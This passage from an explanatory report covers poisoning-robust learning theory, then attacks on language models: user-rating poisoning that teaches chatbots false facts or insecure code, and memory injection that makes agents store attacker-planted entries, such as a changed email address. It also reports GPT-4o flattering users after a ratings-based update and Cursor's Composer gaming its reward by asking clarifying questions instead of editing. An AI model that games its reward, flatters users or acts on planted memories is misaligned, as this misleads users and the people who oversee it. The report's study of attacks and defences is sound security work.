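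The repair, an algorithm called CALruption, never deletes a rule. It keeps requesting labels on disputed cases, but with a lower probability when one of the rules looks bad. If two rules disagree about a case $x$, they require a review probability of at least

$$\hat\rho\left(\frac{\epsilon_l}{\epsilon_k}\right)^2.$$

Here $\hat\rho$ is the share of all cases on which the two rules disagree, $\epsilon_l$ is the precision the learner is currently aiming for, and $\epsilon_k$ is roughly how much worse the weaker of the two rules appears to be than the best rule. If a rule seems to be 25 points worse than the best and disagrees with it on 30% of cases, then at a precision of 1/32 the learner still asks about disputed cases with a probability of about 0.5%. It weights each label by one over its selection probability, as before, and uses an estimator that limits the influence of rare, heavily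 weighted labels. The training periods also get longer, so early labels matter less over time.

If $C$ measures the total corruption over $n$ cases, the final rule's error exceeds that of the best rule by at most a chosen $\epsilon$ plus a term proportional to $C/n$. The number of extra labels needed is roughly proportional to $C$. However, the constants are so large that for an $\epsilon$ of ten percentage points, the theorem requires more than 70 million cases before multiplying by a logarithmic factor. Chen, Du and Jamieson acknowledge that the algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

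The RobustCAL analysis assumes an attacker who corrupts labels on a schedule fixed in advance, while the cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Most of this report considers the opposite attacker, who controls the cases but not the labels. That attacker can never make a perfect rule look bad, because correct labels always agree with it. But if the model is too simple to contain a perfect rule, the attacker can start with genuine cases that the best available rule gets wrong. RobustCAL might then delete that rule even though every label was correct.

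### Certifying one prediction at a time

A detector with a low average error can still wrongly flag a particular small developer's app. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee for each prediction instead. The learner returns a label $y$ and a number $\eta$, and $y$ is correct as long as the true rule is in the class the learner considers and the attacker has corrupted no more than a share $\eta$ of the training data. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knew the test case in advance and aimed all the corrupted data at it.

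Suppose a detector gives each file a score, and the true rule is a single cut-off with malware above it. The detector learns a cut-off from 1,000 training files. A new file scores above this learned cut-off, and 30 training files labelled as malware have scores between the cut-off and the new file's score. If the new file were harmless, the true cut-off would be above its score, and all 30 labels would be wrong. An attacker who corrupted at most 29 training files (2.9%) could not have caused 30 wrong labels, so the learner can certify the new file as malware against any such attacker.

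With a more complicated class of rules, the learner can add many copies of the new case to the training data, labeled the opposite of what it predicted, then retrain and count how many of the original examples the resulting rule gets wrong. If even the best such rule gets many of them wrong, the original prediction is safe.

Earlier certificates guaranteed only that a prediction would not change. One method splits the training data into parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a vote. A poisoned example can affect only one classifier, so if 100 classifiers vote 70 to 30, nineteen poisoned examples cannot reverse the result. But the majority may have been wrong before any poisoning. As Balcan and colleagues point out, a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable in this sense.

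The stronger certificate is much more useful when the labels are correct. The true rule then fits every example, however many the attacker has added, so if all the rules that fit the data agree on a prediction, it must be right. The most the attacker can do is keep the learner uncertain by crowding out informative examples. These guarantees fail if the model's inputs lack the information needed to decide correctly. No rule based on the refund software's inputs could separate a full box from an empty one, so the true rule was never in the class.

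Balcan and colleagues warn that when a learner chooses which labels to request, the attacker can use the entire corruption budget on those labels. An attacker who can corrupt 1% of a stream of 10,000 cases could corrupt all of the first 100 requested labels. Their algorithm still issues valid certificates against such an attacker, but an operator has to measure the budget as a share of the requested labels, not of the whole stream. The backdoor attack ALA gained a similar advantage by filling most of the first labelled batch.

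Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, found that when an attacker replaces a share $\eta$ of the training data to target one case, the best error rate any learner can achieve is proportional to $d\,\eta$. Here $d$ is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the class of rules can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with ten features has $d=11$, so at $\eta=0.1\%$ the product is about 1%. For a linear classifier on the 2,381 features of the Windows malware data described earlier, the product at the same $\eta$ is over 2, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

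### Learners that can decline to answer

In 2023 Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty introduced a model that is closer to the attacks in this report. Some cases are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and an attacker can insert any number of others. Every label is correct. The learner can abstain on any case, and never finds out which cases the attacker inserted. It is penalized for every wrong answer, but for an abstention only if the attacker did not insert the case.

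A single cut-off shows why abstaining helps. The labels so far leave a gap between the highest case known to be harmless and the lowest known to be harmful. If the learner had to answer, an attacker could keep sending cases from the middle of the gap, where it could only guess. A learner that abstains inside the gap is never wrong. The $k$-th honest case falls inside only if it is closer to the true cut-off than every earlier honest case on its side, which has a probability of at most $2/k$. Over $T$ honest cases, the expected number of abstentions is therefore at most

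$$2\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1T\right),$$

or about 20 for $T=10{,}000$. Inserted cases only narrow the gap, so the attacker cannot raise this number.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, extend this to any class with a finite VC dimension $d$. Let $V$ be the set of rules that fit all the labels so far, and $\rho_k(V)$ the probability that $V$ can label $k$ fresh honest cases in every possible way. The learner tracks its remaining uncertainty with

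$$\Theta=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V),$$

where $\beta$ is a number the operator chooses. When a case arrives, the learner works out what $\Theta$ would be after each possible label. If both values are still large it abstains, and otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more. A wrong prediction leaves at most three quarters of $\Theta$. Since $\Theta$ starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$ and never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most

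$$\frac{d\,\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)},$$

and the expected number of abstentions on honest cases is at most $2T/\beta$. For a linear classifier with ten features and 10,000 cases, setting $\beta=10{,}000$ allows at most 352 mistakes and two such abstentions. Setting $\beta=100$ allows 176 mistakes and 200 abstentions.

These figures assume the learner knows the distribution of honest cases. If it doesn't, and the attacker fixes the inserted cases in advance, Blanchard and colleagues show that the best possible trade-off is roughly $T^{\alpha}$ mistakes against $d\,T^{1-\alpha}$ abstentions, for any $\alpha$ from 0 up to 1. Earlier in 2026, Yu and Blanchard's *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* gave the first result for all such classes, with both kinds of error growing roughly like $T^{3/4}$. Attackers who react to the learner are harder to handle, and the bound for linear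 classifiers with $p$ features then includes a term of order $p^5(\ln T)^5$. With ten features and a hidden constant of 1, this term exceeds $T$, the total number of cases, until $T$ passes a trillion.

In the work above, a single label rules out every rule that contradicts it. This doesn't work when labels are noisy, because the label itself may be wrong. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrected some of the arguments in the 2023 paper and gave the first analysis of this kind of attacker with noisy labels. The analysis covers only single cut-offs and requires the learner to know the distribution of honest cases.

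Even with perfect labels, the model differs from a review queue because it doesn't penalize abstaining on an inserted case. When an operator sends those cases to people, each one takes reviewer time, so an attacker who keeps sending cases from the gap fills the queue without changing the theoretical score.

These theorems also assume that the learner sees either every label or only the labels of cases it answered, whereas in a review queue, labels usually arrive for the cases the model did not settle on its own. Seeing every label suits Blanchard and colleagues' example of a processor that either guesses which way a program will branch or waits, and finds out the correct branch in both cases.

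Counting mistakes also understates the harm of a targeted attack. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) contrasts this model with poisoning that aims to make the learner get one particular case wrong. In this model, that mistake adds only one to the total, though it may be the only one that matters to the sender of a blocked bid.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

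A learner judged by regret can make up for early errors later, so regret is a poor measure when a single error can be catastrophic. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up losses. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding it at all of them.

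Their agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent also relies on an assumption called local generalisation, that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Here $\mu_t(x,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe for input $x$, $\pi$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ is a constant. In the paper's example, a doctor who can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray can probably also ignore a 3.1 mm one of the same density in the same place.

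They first show that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. This holds even when the inputs are random rather than chosen by an attacker.

The positive result requires a policy simple enough to learn. On familiar inputs, the agent runs an ordinary online learning algorithm and occasionally asks for help. It always asks when an input is too far from anything it has asked about. As the number of steps grows, both the share of steps on which it asks and its total risk beyond the mentor's approach zero.

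How simple the policy class must be depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker chooses exact inputs, the class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure than the VC dimension. Even single cut-offs on a continuous scale don't meet this requirement, because an attacker can keep choosing inputs that halve the range where the cut-off could lie. A finite VC dimension is enough if the attacker controls only the distribution of the inputs and cannot concentrate them too much in any small region. That condition excludes attackers who place cases right on a decision boundary.

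The mentor's policy must also be fixed and depend only on what the agent can see, which rules out a clerk who opens the box and uses information the agent lacks. Although the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor falls in the long run, an attacker could still send a month's worth of unfamiliar cases in a single afternoon.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to agents that must also earn a high reward. They object that some earlier definitions of regret compare the agent with a better policy only from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has caused an irreversible disaster can still score perfectly. Their definition starts the agent and the mentor in the same situation and compares how each does when it follows its own choices from there.

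The bound on average regret shrinks very slowly when an input has many measurements. With $n$ measurements, the bound after $T$ steps falls roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, so with ten measurements, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps.

### Which assumptions deployed systems break

Operators can enforce the main assumption behind random checks themselves, by selecting cases truly at random and recording the probability of selection. The other guarantees depend more on how attackers behave and on whether the model can represent the true relationship between cases and labels.

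| Guarantee | Labels | Attacker | Class of rules | Where deployed systems fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low regret from random labels (*Prediction, Learning, and Games*) | Any, but the learner only matches the labels it gets | Can react to the past, but not foresee the next coin flip | A finite list | Many select by score alone, and rare attacks barely affect average error |
| Recovery from corrupted labels (Chen, Du and Jamieson) | Some wrong | Fixes label corruption in advance and cannot choose cases | A finite list | Attackers choose cases and react |
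| Certified predictions (Balcan and colleagues) | Wrong only within the corruption budget, in the main version | Alters a limited share of examples and may know the target | Contains the true rule | Operators don't know the attacker's share, and models miss features |
| Few mistakes and few honest abstentions (Blanchard and colleagues) | Always correct, and available for every case or every answered case | Inserts any number of cases | Contains the true rule, with finite VC dimension | Labels are scarce, honest traffic drifts, and abstentions use up reviews |
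| Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor (Plaut and colleagues) | From a fixed mentor who is never certain to cause catastrophe | Chooses inputs, or only their distribution | Contains the mentor's policy and is learnable | Reviewers see more than the model, and attackers choose exact inputs |

Drift affects more than the abstention results. The $v/(1-v)$ limit on shifting a traffic detector also assumes that honest traffic stays the same. The regret bound for random labels still holds under drift, but it compares the learner with the best single rule for the whole period, and that rule may perform poorly after a year of new malware.

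These theorems give weak guarantees for large neural networks, whose VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights. ResNet50 has over 25 million weights, so any bound proportional to $d$ exceeds the number of cases in most streams. An operator could still use the network to score cases and apply a guarantee only to a simpler decision, such as which of 100 cut-offs to use. The regret bound for random labels would then hold with $N=100$, as long as the network stayed fixed. If the operator retrained it every month on cases that an attacker helped to choose, the 100 rules would change, and the comparison would have to start again each time.

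## Chatbots retrained on users' ratings

Most of the guarantees above require labels from someone the operator can trust. A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings may have no such person. Each user types the prompt, influences which answers the model might give, and then rates the one that appears with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Attackers therefore control $q(x)$, $s(x)$ and the label in their own conversations.

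These labels are also hard to check. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, and people can reasonably like a false answer, such as a joke or fiction. Even when a reviewer can show that an answer is false, they cannot show that the user lied about liking it.

### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

After a chatbot has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further on judgements of its answers, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the basic step, as described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. User ratings can be one of these signals.

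Users rate too few answers for a company to score every training response from their ratings alone, so it may first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark a message with a heart, and about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers used a million messages to train a reward model to estimate the chance of a heart from the message and the conversation before it. They then trained the chatbot partly on that estimate, having it write four responses to each prompt and learn from the best one.

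They raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% in the reward model's training data so that the model had enough to learn from. Relative to a message without a heart, each heart then counted about 110 times as much as it would have in a random sample. About 100,000 of the million examples had hearts, so an attacker who had left 1,000 of those hearts would have controlled 1% of the positive examples.

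Anyone who rates every reply also has an advantage over users who rarely rate any. Someone who sends 200 messages and puts a heart on every reply leaves as many hearts as Meta's users typically leave on 200,000 replies.

Other methods don't use a reward model. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains the chatbot directly on single answers that people marked good or bad. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other.

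### An early attack through prompts alone

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who only sends prompts and never rates anything. Companies reuse some users' prompts in training, where the model answers them again and a reward model scores the answers. The attacker looks for prompts that produce abusive answers the reward model mistakes for good ones. Each prompt contains the same trigger, such as a politician's name. The mistaken score works like a wrong pseudo-label, and the model learns to be abusive when the trigger appears.

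The researchers estimated that 2 to 10 attackers could supply 1% of the training prompts. They based this on an early OpenAI model whose users had contributed about 38 prompts each and whose training sets held 4,000 to 20,000 prompts, but those figures give 2 to 6 attackers.

With 1% of the prompts poisoned, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had an average toxicity score of 0.254 when the trigger was present and 0.078 when it was absent. A simpler way of choosing the prompts gave 0.138 and 0.109. Poisoning more prompts with the stronger method did not raise the score with the trigger above its 1% level. It was 0.179 at 5% poisoning and 0.217 at 50%. On one dataset, training the smallest model on randomly chosen prompts that mentioned the trigger made it as toxic as the full attack did. Chance probably accounts for part of these results.

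The attack also relied on weak reward models, small classifiers of toxicity or sentiment. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that more capable chatbots might refuse many of the prompts. As a defence, they suggested passing high-scoring answers to several reward models and dropping any answer that at least one of them classifies as toxic.

### Why the attacker wants an even chance

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who both prompts the chatbot and rates its answers. Earlier attacks on preference data usually assumed that the attacker could write both the prompt and the answer. An ordinary user can't write the model's answers, but can ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. The attacker then rates the answer up if the model gives the false statement and down if it gives the true one. A company that later trains on those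 ratings may teach the model to prefer the false statement even when nobody has asked it to choose.

Most of the experiments used KTO. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, its loss is

$$1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r(x,y)-z_0\,]\big),\qquad r(x,y)=\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $f$ is $+1$ for a thumbs-up and $-1$ for a thumbs-down, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is a constant, and $z_0$ is a baseline that starts at zero.

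The paper attributes the attack's strength partly to prompts for which $r$ is near zero. At the start of training, however, the two models are identical, so $r$ is zero for every prompt. An even chance helps the attacker because of how often the attacker gets each answer and how far a rating can then move the model.

Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability $p$ and the true one otherwise. A thumbs-up on the false answer raises its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, in proportion to $1-p$, the same factor that determined how fast a model learns a trigger. A thumbs-down on the true answer raises them in proportion to $p$. The average effect of one rated conversation is therefore proportional to

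$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p).$$

This is largest when $p$ is one half. If $p$ is 1%, the attacker hardly ever gets the false answer to reward, and the frequent thumbs-down on the true answer changes little. If $p$ is 99%, the model has almost nothing left to learn. A conversation at 50% teaches the model about 25 times as much as one at 1% or 99%.

Models' choices are close enough to random for the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, did so 47% of the time. Zephyr-7B, the model in the main experiments, included it in 68% of its responses, sometimes with other text around it. For the invented facts, the researchers built the training examples from pregenerated statements and assigned the ratings by script. A real attacker using Zephyr would probably have collected messier examples.

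### What 200 bad examples taught the model

The training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned. The rest came from a public preference dataset, which stood in for ratings by honest users. The researchers invented an animal called a wag and tested whether the trained model would choose a false statement about it over a sensible one.

Before training, Zephyr chose the false statement 5% of the time. After training on the attacker's ratings, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% when the attacker had also added the question "What is a Wag?" to the end of each prompt. An attacker who could put questions and false answers directly into the training data raised the rate to 97%.

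Hillel and colleagues also tried to teach the model false financial news, such as a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 share index. In a third test, they rewarded code that connects to a website without checking its security certificate, which could let someone intercept the data. The version of the paper revised for the ICLR conference adds tests in which the model answered freely.

| What the attacker tried to teach | Attacker's answer in multiple-choice tests | Attacker's answer in free text |
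|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | From 5% to 65% | Little effect except with far more poisoned data |
| False financial news | From 34% to 80.7% | Little effect except with far more poisoned data |
| Insecure code | 53% after training | 60% after training |

The 53% for insecure code is weak evidence by itself, because random guessing between two options would give about 50%. The 60% is more worrying, because a programmer would ask for code in much the same way and might not notice the missing check.

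When the model could reply freely, it largely went back to its earlier answers on false facts, even with up to 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. When half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, 16% of its free answers contained the attacker's claim. The conference poster for *LLM Hypnosis* gives 11% for the invented animal and 8% for financial news, both with large amounts of training data. It also gives 86.7% for financial news in the multiple-choice test, instead of 80.7%.

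The two kinds of test may differ so much because the same increase in log-odds changes a probability far less when it starts near zero. Moving from 5% to 51% takes an increase of about 3 in log-odds. If a model writing freely had a one-in-a-million chance of making the same false claim, that increase would raise the chance only to about one in 50,000. A multiple-choice question shows the model the claim, which gives it a higher starting probability. If a model already wrote insecure code 10% of the time, the same increase would raise that to 69%. Hillel and colleagues likewise think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it a new fact.

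With direct access to the training data, however, the attacker got the invented facts into 93% of free answers, so a low starting probability cannot be the whole explanation. Much of what the model learned from the ratings must have applied only to the artificial prompts in which the attacker gave them.

### Would it work on a commercial chatbot?

In the tests on financial news, honest ratings mostly failed to cancel the effect of the attacker's. The multiple-choice success rate was still 73% when the training set contained 10,000 ordinary examples. The paper gives the ratio of poisoned to ordinary examples as 1:100, which would mean that about 100 poisoned examples were enough. It found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training set, much as in the fine-tuning experiments on backdoors described earlier.

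Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary users' ratings do little to cancel the attacker's ratings because they concern other subjects. This seems plausible for a made-up animal, but real users do ask about the S&P 500, and their ratings might counteract the attacker's. However, users can vote down a false answer only after the model has started to give it, so at first the attacker's ratings may be the only ones on that answer.

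Results from a training set of about 10,000 examples may not extend to the ratings of hundreds of millions of users. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that most evidence for this kind of vulnerability comes from experiments, and cites a theoretical analysis that found an attacker may need to add many poisoned preferences. That analysis covers attackers who add data to a fixed collection, so it is closer to the direct-access experiment than to the attack through ratings.

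The training method mattered too. Under DPO, with the same proportion of poisoned data, the attacker's answer appeared in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of free answers. The paper calls these effects comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below the 51% or 65% under KTO. The result suggests that the attack isn't confined to one method, though a company using DPO would face much less risk from it.

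Zephyr is also a small model, and Hillel and colleagues trained it only on preferences, with no separate reward for accuracy or safety. They did not filter the ratings or limit how many could come from one account. They acknowledge that commercial services may have safeguards they could not test.

The paper's abstract describes an attack by "a single unprivileged user", and one person could rate 200 answers in a few days. But the poisoned share was 10% in the main tests, and one user of a large service would contribute only a tiny fraction of the ratings. The insecure-code result seems the most relevant to a widely used chatbot, because the attack worked in free text with only 200 poisoned examples and few users are likely to vote against code that runs.

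### When honest ratings changed ChatGPT

User ratings have already helped make a major chatbot worse without any attacker involved. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided this behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

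The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that this signal and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Adding a second signal can change which answer a model favours, even if the original signal stays the same. Suppose the original signal scores a frank answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while a signal based on users' ratings scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the company uses a weighted sum of the two scores, the flattering answer gets the higher total when the second signal has more than 40% of the weight of the first. The same effect would help an attacker who wanted to change the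 model's behaviour in one area.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, as one would expect of a model trained to win their approval. The model also did well on automated tests, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but the company released it because of the positive results from users.

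The episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from ratings. The update also included changes to the chatbot's memory and newer training data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. (Attackers can also tamper with a system's stored memory, which requires no retraining.)

Meta's experiment isolated the effect of ratings better because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while the weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a trial. The version with a weight of 0.1 got 9.7% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 got 28% more.

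Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The chatbot's tone also became noticeably more bubbly. When the researchers pushed too hard for hearts, they unintentionally taught it to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often use a heart to say goodbye.

### Filtering, weighting and capping

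Meta's researchers described user feedback as occasionally adversarial but did little to filter it. Their reward model sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request, since users seldom put hearts on refusals. They tried to remove the examples responsible with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. They kept the adversarial examples in the training data and relied on the separate safety reward.

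That reward may not protect against false facts. Meta used the safety reward to score answers to deliberately hostile prompts, and the predicted hearts to score answers to ordinary ones. If an attacker had taught the reward model to favour a false claim about a company, the claim would have come up mostly in answers to ordinary prompts. A low weight on hearts would have limited how much of the training went towards pleasing users, and a penalty kept the chatbot from moving too far from its original behaviour, but neither measure checks whether an answer is true.

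A weight works more like a cap on an attacker's influence if the company adds up all the scores for each answer. If the signal from ratings runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.1, an attacker who controls it completely can change the difference between two answers' total scores by at most 0.2. That could still decide which answer scores higher when the other signals rate the two about equally, as they might with a claim about an obscure company.

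OpenAI's response was mostly about testing and weighting. The company promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when trials with users went well, and to test for sycophancy before release. Such tests are suited to detecting changes that affect everyone, but a model can learn one false fact and still pass them. In Hillel and colleagues' direct-access experiment, Zephyr's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. The focused attack on spam filters evaded RONI for a similar reason.

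OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This might make an attack harder, because fake users would have to keep coming back for weeks. But companies have fewer of these signals to learn from, and the signals depend on much more than a single answer. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active in their second week, but cautioned that such long-term signals are much harder to predict.

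OpenAI does not mention a limit on ratings per user account in either of its write-ups. If a company counted at most five ratings per account in each round of training, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply 200. This would stop a casual attacker, but the spammers who used hijacked webmail accounts to send false "not spam" reports had large numbers of accounts. The limit would also discard some ratings from the honest users who rate most often.

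A company could also filter out ratings where the prompt already contains most of the answer, such as a request to choose at random between two statements, which is an unusual thing to rate. Attackers could reword their prompts to get past it, and the filter would also catch some honest users, who often paste in text for the chatbot to edit. But a filtered rating would only lose its influence on training, so a mistake would not harm the user.

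Random checks would work better here than they do against a single piece of malware, because the attacker needs many ratings. If people reviewed a random 1% of all rated conversations, they would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one of the attacker's 200. A reviewer who found one could look through everything else that account had rated. With a million rated conversations, though, people would have to review 10,000 of them.

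Research on training methods that better resist these attacks is at an earlier stage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) deals with attackers who reverse the preferences in a dataset. An attacker who rates a chatbot's answers also chooses the prompts, so a method designed for reversed labels may not be enough.

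## Agents that learn from operators' approvals and corrections

An agent is a language model that acts on someone's behalf, such as by answering email, writing code or paying invoices. The operator, who supervises the agent, can approve an action in advance, correct it, or tell the agent not to ask next time. Operators seldom want to mislead their own agent, so attackers are more likely to be outsiders who write the emails, support tickets and web pages the agent reads.

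An operator's response can have a lasting effect in three ways. The developer can change the model's weights by training on it, the agent can write it into a memory that it consults later, or the software can record a standing permission to act without asking. A bad lesson in the weights affects everyone who uses the model, and nobody can find it by reading the weights. A bad memory or permission usually affects only one person or organisation, who can read it and delete it.

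### New weights every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses to its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (words and fragments of words) from sessions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if performance hasn't dropped significantly. In a trial on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar open-source system, which updates a coding agent when users accept or reject its suggestions.

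Most programmers respond honestly, because they want working code. But an outsider can influence what they respond to. Someone who maintains a popular library could write documentation that leads the agent to use it insecurely, and programmers may well keep the resulting code if it runs. An attacker with a Cursor account could also submit fake responses, much as attackers can fake a chatbot's ratings. Jackson and colleagues report ways the model gamed its rewards, but do not discuss hostile users.

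The amount of data gives some protection. If a cycle used two billion tokens and the average session had 40,000, an attacker would need about 500 sessions in five hours to supply 1% of the data. Far fewer might be enough on a subject that hardly any legitimate sessions cover.

Tests, or users' responses within hours, should reveal a change that made Composer worse for everyone, but they might never reveal a preference for one insecure library. Cursor could presumably restore an earlier version quickly, but if it took a week to notice the problem, it would have to discard as many as 33 later updates or try to train the preference out of the model.

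An agent can also influence which of its own actions people judge. Cursor's coding agent Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward never penalised it for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

### Memories that an email can plant

Some agents write what they read into long-term memory without asking anyone. In an example from *MemEvoBench*, a medical assistant may store the claim that caffeine relieves headaches because a user honestly confirmed it. An outsider may not need a user's confirmation. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an attack that requires only a message to the agent's owner. In one example, the attacker writes that a colleague's email address has changed. The agent stores the new address, and the owner's next email to that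 colleague goes to the attacker. Across five agents and four language models, about 98% of attacks got into memory, and they later took effect at an average rate of about 60%.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the steps of a similar attack separately. They hid an instruction in a document, such as a news article or piece of code, telling the assistant to remember an invented fact about its user. They then placed the false memory among genuine ones and tested the assistant in new conversations without the document. The table covers memories meant to change an agent's actions, for example by making it upload files to the attacker's server.

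| Model | Stored the false memory | Retrieved it for a related / unrelated request | Acted on it once retrieved, related / unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% / 13% | 83% / 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% / 13% | 79% / 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% / 14% | 60% / 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% / 13% | 89% / 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% / 18% | 82% / 12% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% / 15% | 80% / 11% |

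Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted mainly at the first step. Once a false memory was stored, the model acted on it in 60% of related tasks. It also stored 64% of the false memories about a user's preferences and beliefs. Across all steps, the attack on agents' actions succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated tasks.

The researchers also tried 25 of the attacks by hand on each of three public websites, and 24 worked on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude and 22 on Kimi. These attacks had already worked in the main tests, so the results show that the method works on real products but don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

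An owner who tried out a poisoned agent on a few random tasks would probably notice nothing, because the agent seldom retrieves the bad entry from its memory until it gets a related request. Reading through the memory is a better check. The owner can delete a bad entry in seconds and keep the rest, but can't recall an email the agent has already sent to the wrong address.

### How much do honest memories protect?

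*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, the best-known attack of this kind. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory. For instance, a hospital's agent stores past requests with its reasoning and retrieves the most similar ones as examples for new requests. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a note that A's records are now under patient B. The agent repeats this in its reasoning, which is saved to memory. The attacker then resends the request with shorter and shorter notes until the memory pairs an ordinary question about A with reasoning that looks up B.

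In tests on three kinds of agent, 98.2% of the attack requests produced the bad reasoning, and the agents followed it in 76.8% of later requests about the victim. The online shopping agent stored only requests that its user judged successful, but an attacker who is the user can judge their own attack requests successful.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, consider these conditions idealised, because a real agent would already have many legitimate memories. In their test with GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty, and less than 7% of the time when it started with six legitimate entries, two of them about the same patient. When the agent retrieved ten entries for each request instead of three, the success rate rose to 38%.

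Dong and colleagues had also found that raising the number of honest requests from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 69% to 31% on one set of patient records, but only from 99% to 98% on shopping.

The two studies' results probably differ because they used different honest entries. When an agent retrieves only three memories, entries about the same patient compete for those three places, much as cases compete for places in a small review queue. In Dong and colleagues' main tests, the honest requests had nothing to do with the victim, so most of them would not compete. The tests on patient records may be an exception because, as the researchers note, those questions are short and look much alike whichever patient they concern.

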